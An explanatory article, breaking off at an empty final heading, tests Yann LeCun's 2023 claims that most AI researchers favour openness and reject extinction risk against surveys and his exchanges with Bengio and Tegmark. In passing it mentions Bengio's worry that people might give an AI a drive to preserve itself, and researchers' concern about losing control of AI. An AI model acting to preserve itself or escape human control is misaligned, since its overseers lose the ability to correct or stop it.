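# Yann LeCun's claim that a "silent majority" of AI researchers favours open AI research

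## What did LeCun say, and to whom?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called on a "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" to speak up for open-source AI and against the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Later that month he told the physicist Max Tegmark that most academics supported open AI research and that the researchers who feared disaster were exceptions. He also said that the heads of three leading AI companies were lobbying for rules that would benefit them.

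*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun held much the same view three years later, after he had left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), reports that on 22 November 2026 he reposted a video of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, testifying to the US Senate in July 2023. He accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI for seven years so that governments would outlaw open models.

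### The people and the terms

LeCun is a French-American computer scientist. He joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988 and there developed convolutional neural networks, which became the standard method for image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks. Journalists often call the three the godfathers of AI.

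By 2023 the other two had come to disagree with him about risk. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, left Google that year to speak freely about the threat he saw. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, signed an open letter in March asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Tegmark, published the letter. LeCun thought they were badly mistaken. Fortune (2023) reported that at a press event in Paris in June, he called the notion of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected that to take many years and trusted experts not to build a system they knew to be unsafe.

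Participants in the dispute use several terms loosely. Here, *open research* means publishing methods and results so that others can check and build on them. *Open-source AI* is AI that anyone is free to use, study, change and share, including its code, its trained model and, on strict definitions, information about its training data. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. LeCun often calls models "open source" when they are only open-weight. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *Regulatory capture* is when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public, for instance by shutting out competitors.

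Meta had a stake in openness. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a large language model whose weights outsiders could download. LeCun wrote that autumn that widespread interest in the first Llama had persuaded Meta's leadership to release Llama 2. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not release the weights of their leading models. Governments were also starting to act on AI. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the US government, and on 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

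LeCun feared restrictions on the "freedom to compute", a phrase that Benzinga's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Overbearing AI Regulations* attributed to Julian Togelius, his colleague at New York University. However, LeCun wrote on 1 November that regulating the deployment of products was fine but that he opposed regulating research and development, particularly through arbitrary limits on computing power. In September, he had told the Senate intelligence committee that not every model "can or should be open sourced" and that proprietary models also had a role (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

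### The call to the silent majority

LeCun posted his call on Facebook and on X, formerly Twitter. The X post appeared shortly before he announced a keynote at MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference that ran from 8 to 12 October 2023, and the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the Facebook quarrel that followed took place on a weekend. This suggests he posted the call on the weekend of 7–8 October or in the days right after it.

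He described the majority in three bullet points, which can be read in two ways. Its members do not believe in extinction scenarios, *or* they believe that people have agency in making AI powerful, reliable and safe, *and* they think open-source platforms are the best way to do so. In logic, "and" usually binds more tightly than "or", so the majority would include everyone who rejects extinction scenarios, whatever they think of open source. The words "to do so" also support this reading, since they tie the third belief to the second. But one can just as naturally read the first two beliefs as alternatives and the third as a requirement for everyone, which would exclude a researcher who rejects extinction scenarios but prefers closed models.

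Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, 60 reject extinction scenarios and 30 think open-source platforms are best. On the first reading, LeCun's group has at least 60 members, a majority. On the second, it has at most 30. The post can also be read more loosely, as rhetoric about a single camp that holds all three beliefs, and that camp could be smaller still. So evidence that most researchers hold one of the beliefs does not establish that most hold the others. VentureBeat's summary blurred the beliefs together, describing the silent majority as people who believe in the power and reliability of AI and leaving out both extinction and open source.

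Bengio answered point by point on Facebook. On extinction, he wrote that the issue was prudence, not belief in particular scenarios. He said nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe alongside powerful AI systems whose goals conflicted with their own, and nobody yet knew how to design systems that avoided this problem. He also worried about people who seemed to welcome the prospect of machines succeeding humans, naming the computer scientist Rich Sutton, because they might deliberately give an AI system a drive to preserve itself. Even if people learned how to build safe AI, he argued, society would still have to prevent misuse, excessive concentration of power and the creation of entities that were smarter than people and had their own interests.

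Bengio agreed with LeCun about agency but complained that, by his estimate, the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. He said that denying the risks would not help close that gap.

He was more torn about open source, which he said he had supported all his adult life, but he objected to openly releasing future systems. He argued that AI would become more dangerous in the wrong hands as it grew more powerful, and that releasing it to everyone would be like handing out weapons. He compared LeCun's case to the libertarian argument for letting anyone own a machine gun, and pointed out that governments do not let just anybody build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets.

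LeCun replied that researchers should design AI systems to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes. He disputed the spending claim, saying that a great deal of money already went into making AI safe and reliable. The two men may have been counting different things. On LeCun's view of the problem, money spent making current products dependable is safety spending, but much of that work would do little about the future systems that worried Bengio. LeCun also rejected the weapons comparison, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. The thread grew to more than 150 comments. Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who also directed research at Microsoft Semantic Machines, took Bengio's side on weapons, and Bengio conceded that restricting access to powerful systems could reduce the harm without eliminating the risk.

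Bengio did not challenge LeCun's claim that a majority exists. His three points concern whether the supposed majority is right, and he could have made them all while granting that it exists. An argument from prudence requires only a danger that nobody can rule out, however few people worry about it.

LeCun made a blunter claim about numbers on X in the same month, apparently a little before his call to the silent majority. Another user had written that it was hard to get the public to care about AI risk because the subject is so emotionally demanding. LeCun answered that the public in North America and the European Union was scared enough already, and that the "*vast* majority of AI scientists and engineers", himself included, thought the whole debate about existential risk overblown. This claim has no "or" to soften it and does not mention open source. Thinking the debate overblown is also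 a weaker belief than thinking extinction impossible, since a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent might still hold it.

### The reply to Tegmark

On 29 October, three days before the British summit opened, Tegmark wrote on X that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for taking existential risk seriously. He wrote that the arguments for this risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone", and listed the people who had made them: Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic.

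LeCun's long answer, posted the same day, makes most sense as a retort to that list. Tegmark had hinted at corporate lobbying on LeCun's side, and LeCun wrote back that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In answer to Tegmark's appeal to eminent names, LeCun claimed, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, that the majority of the academic community supported open AI research and development, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell as notable exceptions.

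LeCun used the rest of the reply to explain why he cared. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* quoted his warning that the "fearmongering campaigns", if they succeeded, would "*inevitably*" lead to a different catastrophe, in which a small number of companies control AI. He expected those companies to come from the West Coast of the United States and from China, and thought their control over what people read and learn would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. His alternative relied on people's creativity, democracy, markets and product regulation working together. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quoted his argument that AI is no "natural phenomenon beyond our control", since it advances through the work of individual people whom he and Tegmark both knew. LeCun added that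 demanding regulation of their research implied that they were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. He expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture, so he wanted the platforms to be open for everyone to contribute to, as Wikipedia is.

The Decoder misreported two details of the post. It named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as the third executive LeCun accused, but the opening of the post, embedded by the news site DailyAI, names Amodei third. The Decoder also described the post as directed at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, when LeCun was answering Tegmark.

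LeCun accused the three executives of lobbying, but he said the scientists, naming Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, were only supplying them with "ammunition". The CNBC report that NBC Chicago carried confused the two groups, saying that the executives were giving fuel to people who want advanced AI banned. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report published by The Star that December, kept them apart, attributing the fearmongering to LeCun's fellow scientists and the wish for a ban to others. LeCun himself made the distinction clear on 31 October, when he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business. Hassabis denied the charge of regulatory capture that same day, and Hinton, answering a similar charge from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, cited his own departure from Google. Within days LeCun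 had conceded that Hassabis, at least, was sincere about the risks, though he did not withdraw the complaint about lobbying.

LeCun used the phrase "silent majority" in a call to scientists and engineers at large to describe support for open-source *platforms*. About three weeks later, he wrote to Tegmark about *academic* colleagues and open *research and development*. The two posts therefore concern different groups and different kinds of openness. An engineer at a company that keeps its models closed belongs only to the first group, and a professor can publish every result and still not want the weights of the most powerful models on the internet.

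Tegmark raised a related objection almost at once, saying that existential risk and open source are separate questions. LeCun disagreed because he thought companies would use fear of extinction to get open models banned. He may be right about the politics, but Tegmark had a point about what researchers believe, since someone can fear extinction and favour openness, or do neither.

### Four claims to test

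LeCun produced no survey to support the majorities he claimed, and a silent majority is hard to detect without one. But not everyone invited to a survey answers it. The share who do is the *response rate*, and if their views differ from those of the people who don't, the resulting error is called *non-response bias*. Researchers who find the extinction debate tiresome may well ignore a questionnaire about it, and the survey would then miss the people LeCun had in mind.

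Taken apart, the posts contain four claims that evidence can support or undermine:

1. **Most AI researchers favour openness.** LeCun asserted this of academics in the reply to Tegmark and, on one reading, of scientists and engineers in general in the earlier call. The answer may depend on whether the question concerns published research, open code or downloadable weights.
2. **Most AI researchers reject extinction scenarios.** This could mean that they consider extinction impossible, that they consider it very unlikely, or merely that they think the debate overblown.
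3. **The worried researchers are a few exceptions.** This goes further than the second claim. If 40 per cent of a field took the risk seriously, LeCun would still have his majority, but nobody could call the rest a handful of exceptions.
4. **Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sought regulatory capture.** Here the evidence is what the three men and their companies asked governments to do, and whether those rules would have shut out open models and smaller rivals. Sincere fear on their part would not settle the matter either way, because a person can believe in a danger and also profit from the rules against it.

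## Do most AI researchers favour openness, and openness of what?

Most AI researchers surveyed on openness favour some form of it. Their support is strongest for publishing research and seems more conditional for releasing powerful models that might be dangerous. No known survey from 2023 to 2026 asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models, although much of LeCun's quarrel with Bengio was about that question.

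### What a developer can open

What LeCun called open AI research and development can mean publishing a description of a model's methods, sharing its code and data, or releasing the trained model itself, and companies mix these. OpenAI kept back many details of GPT-4's design and training data, citing competition and safety, but it had earlier released the weights of its speech-recognition model Whisper, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) noted. Meta's first Llama fell in between. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that in February 2023 Meta shared the code and training details but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. A week later someone leaked the weights to the public.

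Scientists need these kinds of openness for different purposes. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires direct access to the model's weights, and a company's online interface does not provide that. But repeating the training also requires the data and the training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes both points. A scientist who cares mainly about replication could therefore find Llama not open enough. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, because Meta restricts how people may use its models, so they do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

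The gap between publishing a method and releasing a model has also widened. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released smaller versions first. Independent researchers built their own copy from OpenAI's technical reports alone, so publishing the method came close to releasing the model. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so very few readers of a paper could build their own copy.

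### The 2019 survey

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in September and October 2019. They wrote to researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) responded. For each aspect of research, respondents chose from six levels of sharing, the highest being that it must be shared every time.

Most respondents favoured sharing every aspect of research, which is good evidence for LeCun's claim. But while 84 per cent chose the top level for sharing a high-level description of the methods, only 22 per cent chose it for sharing the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly, which supports LeCun a little because his first call was not only about professors. However, a survey of this size could miss a modest difference.

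The 22 per cent figure does not measure total support for open models, because someone who wanted developers to release 95 models out of every 100 and hold back five for safety could not have chosen the highest level. The wording also doesn't cover what people think the law should allow. Someone can believe that a company is entitled to keep its model to itself and still object strongly to a law that stops a rival from releasing one. LeCun was mostly defending the freedom to release models, whereas Zhang and colleagues' highest level measures belief in a duty to release them.

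On these figures, at least 62 per cent of respondents thought that researchers must always describe their methods but need not always share the model. Majority support for open research therefore doesn't imply majority support for open weights, even among the same people.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 59 per cent backed review of possible harms before publication. Respondents could support such a review without favouring secrecy, since nearly every paper might still be published, but supporting it does mean accepting possible harm as a reason to check first. About two-thirds also wanted AI safety research to be prioritised more than it was at the time. Many respondents must have both worried about safety and favoured openness, although LeCun's posts tend to treat these as opposing camps.

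Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whom they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in scientific and international organisations and moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Researchers who favoured openness therefore did not necessarily trust Facebook, LeCun's employer, which was later renamed Meta and became the best-known corporate champion of open models in the West.

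This evidence cannot establish what researchers think about later models. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, a few weeks after the survey closed, and ChatGPT came out three years later. Some respondents who wanted everything shared in 2019 may have grown more cautious as models became more useful to criminals, while others may have come to favour more openness after the leading companies stopped publishing.

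### Surveys since ChatGPT

The best recent evidence for LeCun's claim is a University College London survey from June and July 2024 of 4,260 people who had written AI papers, most of them at universities or research organisations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". A majority also thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting AI research priorities, which is close to LeCun's own worry about a few companies controlling AI.

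However, the team did not define "open-source", because people in the field dispute the term. Some respondents may have been thinking of downloadable weights, others of the full package of code and data, and others may have been expressing only a general liking for openness. The question also did not mention danger. Only about one in thirteen of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about the direction of AI may be over-represented.

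The same respondents were much less relaxed about data. Only a quarter thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47 per cent wanted companies to use only material whose creators had given explicit permission, as did 43 per cent of respondents in industry. A researcher with these views might want a company to disclose what it trained on but object to it sharing the data itself, so support for open models does not necessarily mean support for open data.

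A year earlier, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues had run a much smaller survey, published as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They asked experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits whether they agreed with 50 statements about "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. The term means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The team counted Meta among these labs. One statement was that the labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. Of the 51 respondents, 84 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed.

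Several other statements concerned openness of one kind or another:

| AGI labs should... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| review research for potential harms before publishing it | 98% | 2% |
| publish their strategies for making systems safe | 90% | 0% |
| publish the results of internal risk assessments, with some exceptions | 86% | 3% |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models through an online interface | 84% | 6% |
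| not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 84% | 14% |
| have a system for tracking all copies of powerful models' weights | 77% | 3% |
| strongly consider offering powerful models only through an online interface | 76% | 8% |

These experts wanted the companies to be open about safety and to let outsiders examine their models, but they were wary of releasing the weights. LeCun's talk of open and closed camps leaves out this coherent position. Even so, the open-sourcing statement drew more disagreement than most of the 50 statements.

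The survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think. Schuett and colleagues chose 92 people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and for their availability and willingness to take part. Because the sample was hand-picked, the high response rate of 55 per cent does not make it representative. *New Survey* lists 33 participants by name, of whom eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and none gave Meta. The named participants include Stuart Russell, one of LeCun's three "exceptions", and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting open models.

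The London and AGI-lab surveys are compatible, since the same person could agree that advanced models should be open-source and that a company should first show that release is safe. LeCun had told the Senate that not every model should be open. The harder disagreement is over the burden of proof. The statement that Schuett and colleagues tested requires the developer to demonstrate safety before release. Many supporters of open models would put the burden on whoever wants to stop the release, and neither survey shows how many researchers hold that view.

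Björkegren cites a third source, a poll on the website YouCongress, as showing that AI experts are "split" on banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. An even split on so extreme a case would be striking evidence of support for openness only if the sample were representative, and YouCongress does not draw samples. The site records votes for public figures based on what they have said, and its early polls began with AI-generated opinions attributed to well-known people, which users could replace with real quotations. Because the experts in such a poll are the people whose views somebody chose to add, it shows that prominent people disagree but not what proportion of the field holds each view.

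Results from polls of other groups depend heavily on who is asked. In September 2023, AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 47 per cent to 23. The following month, Angert (2023) reported in *Research* for OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, that 75 per cent of business professionals wanted large language models to be open. Neither poll sampled AI researchers, and in both cases the result suited the organisation that published it.

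### Open letters

Some AI researchers did support openness publicly. On 31 October 2023, two days after LeCun's reply to Tegmark, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness that he had signed alongside other AI researchers, executives and campaigners. The signers granted that openly available models carry risks, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

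A letter like this shows that a position has serious supporters, which was worth showing when much of the news coverage was about extinction, but it cannot show that they are a majority. Organisers send a letter to people they expect to agree, those who disagree have no way to record their disagreement, and nobody knows how many people saw it and chose not to sign. Signature counts would hardly favour LeCun anyway, since the pause letter that Bengio signed collected more than 30,000.

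Even a signer may not hold every view in a letter, because people also sign to start a conversation or to support a colleague. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), researchers interviewed signers of the pause letter and asked them to rate whether it reflected their own thoughts and whether they believed a moratorium was necessary.

By 2026 companies were also publishing manifestos for open models, though their motives make that support harder to interpret. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, observes that Nvidia stands to gain if many firms train models and none becomes strong enough to design its own chips. He suspects that other signatories were following their market position or their public-relations department. He says he deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

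### Why academics want open models

Artzi writes that academics cheer for the open side because open models are "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. This makes LeCun's claim about academics more plausible than the surveys alone do. University researchers who cannot afford to train a large model, and cannot inspect a closed one, have an obvious reason to want somebody to release weights. But this also means that academic support for openness is partly self-interested, and it does not show that professors have weighed the dangers and found them small.

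Artzi offers reasons that go beyond self-interest. A variety of models might prevent thinking from becoming uniform and would spread power more widely. People could also keep more of their privacy by running models on their own devices. He takes the security objections seriously. He also points out that volunteers can donate the labour for open-source software, but someone has to pay for the hardware and energy used to train a model.

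In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning, the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue for a broader openness that includes open weights. They trace modern AI to shared algorithms, datasets and software, including the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the programming library PyTorch. They complain that Google DeepMind now delays some papers by six months and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models, and they mention Meta's drastic cuts to FAIR, the research laboratory that LeCun founded. They want universities to invest in open data and open models, but their main concern is the decline in publishing, and Bengio would have little to dispute there.

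Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international panel of experts. The 2026 edition lists several benefits of open weights. Poorer institutions and countries can study and adapt systems they could never afford to build, more people can test the models for flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

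The main danger is that release is irreversible. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explains that a developer cannot recall every copy of a released model or make sure that every copy receives a safety update, and may be unable to monitor or prevent misuse. It also describes broad agreement that a release should be judged by its *marginal* risk, meaning how much it would add to the danger that already exists from closed models and other technologies.

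Researchers who accept that test could still disagree about a particular model, and the same researcher could favour release one year and oppose it the next. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open models did about as well, which lowers the marginal risk of adding one more. Yet OpenAI's testers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Asking researchers whether they favour "open source" cannot show how they would decide a case like this.

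## Are researchers who fear extinction a small minority?

Most AI researchers do not expect AI to wipe out humanity, but a substantial share of those surveyed take the possibility seriously. In the month of LeCun's posts, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to a large survey, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Far fewer, about 3 per cent, called extinction their main worry in the London survey the following summer. LeCun's second claim therefore holds on some readings, but his third holds only if an "exception" means someone who ranks extinction above every other problem with AI.

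### The October 2023 survey

The best evidence comes from a survey that was open when LeCun posted his call and closed five days before his reply to Tegmark. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI might develop, ran it with Sandkühler and other colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes how they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

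The team asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Each respondent also received, at random, one of three more direct questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

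| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

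The typical respondent thought catastrophe unlikely, and 68 per cent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, as did nearly half of the optimists. In September 2026, the estimate of one researcher at a leading company made national news in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Three years earlier, about 1,000 researchers had given a chance of 10 per cent or more, although their estimates also covered disasters that leave people alive.

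If disbelieving in extinction scenarios means thinking them impossible, LeCun was wrong about most researchers, since a majority gave them at least a 5 per cent chance. If it means thinking them very unlikely, the answer depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent, 62 per cent of respondents count as disbelievers on the general question, but only 49 per cent do on the question about losing control of AI.

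LeCun's weaker claim, that most researchers find the debate overblown, has better support. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have had the general public in mind, however, because they took more seriously an argument from Stuart Russell, one of LeCun's "exceptions". Russell argues that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Some 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

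### Believing in a risk and worrying about it most

O'Donovan and colleagues distrusted questions that ask for probabilities, so in the London survey they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. Only 3.4 per cent of answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

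Several other categories overlap with the fear of extinction. Another 4 per cent of answers concerned keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and smaller numbers mentioned superintelligent systems, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, which is generous because some people in those categories surely meant something milder than extinction.

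The team's Responsible AI UK summary was headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because a question about people's greatest worry leaves out their other worries, however serious. For example, only 3.8 per cent of the answers named inequality, but when O'Donovan and colleagues asked about it directly, a large majority of the same respondents were concerned that AI's risks and benefits would fall unequally.

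A researcher might give extinction a 10 per cent chance but worry most about misuse, perhaps because criminals are already using AI and she can do something about it. Grace and colleagues would count her among the 38 to 51 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues would record her under misuse, not in their 3.4 per cent. If half the field thought as she does, both surveys could be accurate.

The probabilities are therefore evidence about whether researchers "believe in extinction scenarios", and the share who answered 10 per cent or more is also evidence about whether the worried are "few exceptions". The London figure measures only how many researchers put extinction first, as Hinton and Bengio have come close to doing in public. On that definition, LeCun was right that such people are rare. But he was arguing against those who think governments should respond to the danger, and people can think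 that without ranking it first.

Some answers to the London survey sound like LeCun's silent majority. One respondent worried only about what people would do with much stupider AI, not about a rogue superintelligence. The greatest worry was hype in 5.1 per cent of answers and existential risk in fewer. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

### Concerned, and unconvinced

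In a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 78 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field ran the survey some time between June 2024 and January 2025. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 of them (about 10 per cent) responded.

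The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. They hardly affect this result, because even if all ten agreed, about three-quarters of the others must have agreed too.

However, 43 per cent of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed both with LeCun that the debate is overblown and with Bengio that the danger calls for prudence. "Catastrophic" is also a broader word than extinction, and the claim that researchers should be concerned is a mild one. The 78 per cent is therefore good evidence that the field regards the subject as legitimate, but weak evidence of how many researchers fear extinction. Field puts LeCun's own estimate of the probability at effectively zero, which would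 make his view unusual, as well as Hinton's and Bengio's.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety terms, and he suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who find an idea far-fetched seldom read about it. Unfamiliarity with the terms also doesn't show that these respondents misunderstood the idea.

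Opinion may have changed since. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as forthcoming. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In October 2023, 35 per cent of the respondents to Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent preferred faster progress. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, and researchers might favour a slower pace because of jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction. Still, a majority for slowing down would be hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few researchers are worried.

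### Objections to the surveys

The 2023 survey may suffer from non-response bias, because LeCun's silent majority may not have answered it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the team paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the extinction questions.

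Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, and their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent. This rules out worried enthusiasts as the source of the result, but it does less to rule out a boycott by people with strong views on the other side. When AI Impacts invited people who declined the 2024 survey to explain why, only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to avoid consequences such as campaigns to slow AI or a distraction from present-day problems. Those two replies show that some of LeCun's silent researchers exist, but not how common they are.

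If none of the roughly 17,000 people who did not respond to the survey would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, the 1,000 or so respondents who did would be about 5 per cent of everyone invited, which one could fairly call a small minority. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be concerned, the share would be about 22 per cent. "Few exceptions" would be accurate only if almost none of the non-respondents were concerned, and nothing in the comparison of the two groups points to a gap that wide. Women were less likely to respond and gave less extreme answers, but people who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk.

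The London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its response rate of about one in thirteen counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from only about 4 per cent of the people invited. They did not pay participants.

Self-selection can distort answers to this sort of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a lightly adapted version of one of Grace's questions before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, but the gap also reflects a different population, a change in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

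Other critics object to the 2023 survey's funding and the phrasing of its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers suspected a bias towards alarm, because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents. Jan Brauner, one of the paper's senior authors, has also co-written a paper with Bengio and Hinton calling for action on extreme AI risks. That is a reason to examine the method closely, but it does not show whether the numbers are wrong, or in which direction.

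The complaint about wording is stronger. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents picked a round number rather than reporting a settled belief.

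Grace defends the result by pointing out that four versions of the question all gave medians of 5 or 10 per cent, but all four asked for a percentage. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believes the chance is tiny would naturally write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That is reasonable, but testing the "1 in X" format on AI researchers would settle the matter better.

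Another difficulty is that the survey question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other disasters. LeCun's post was about extinction, so the survey probably overstates how many researchers disagree with him on that point.

A final objection is that nobody, including AI researchers, can forecast such things. Grace and colleagues largely agree. Their respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. This is a serious problem for using the survey to estimate the danger, but it matters much less here, because LeCun's claim is about what his colleagues believe, and the survey can show that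 even if their beliefs are badly mistaken. Responsible AI UK likewise presents the London answers as valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, not for predicting anything.

### Statements and signatures

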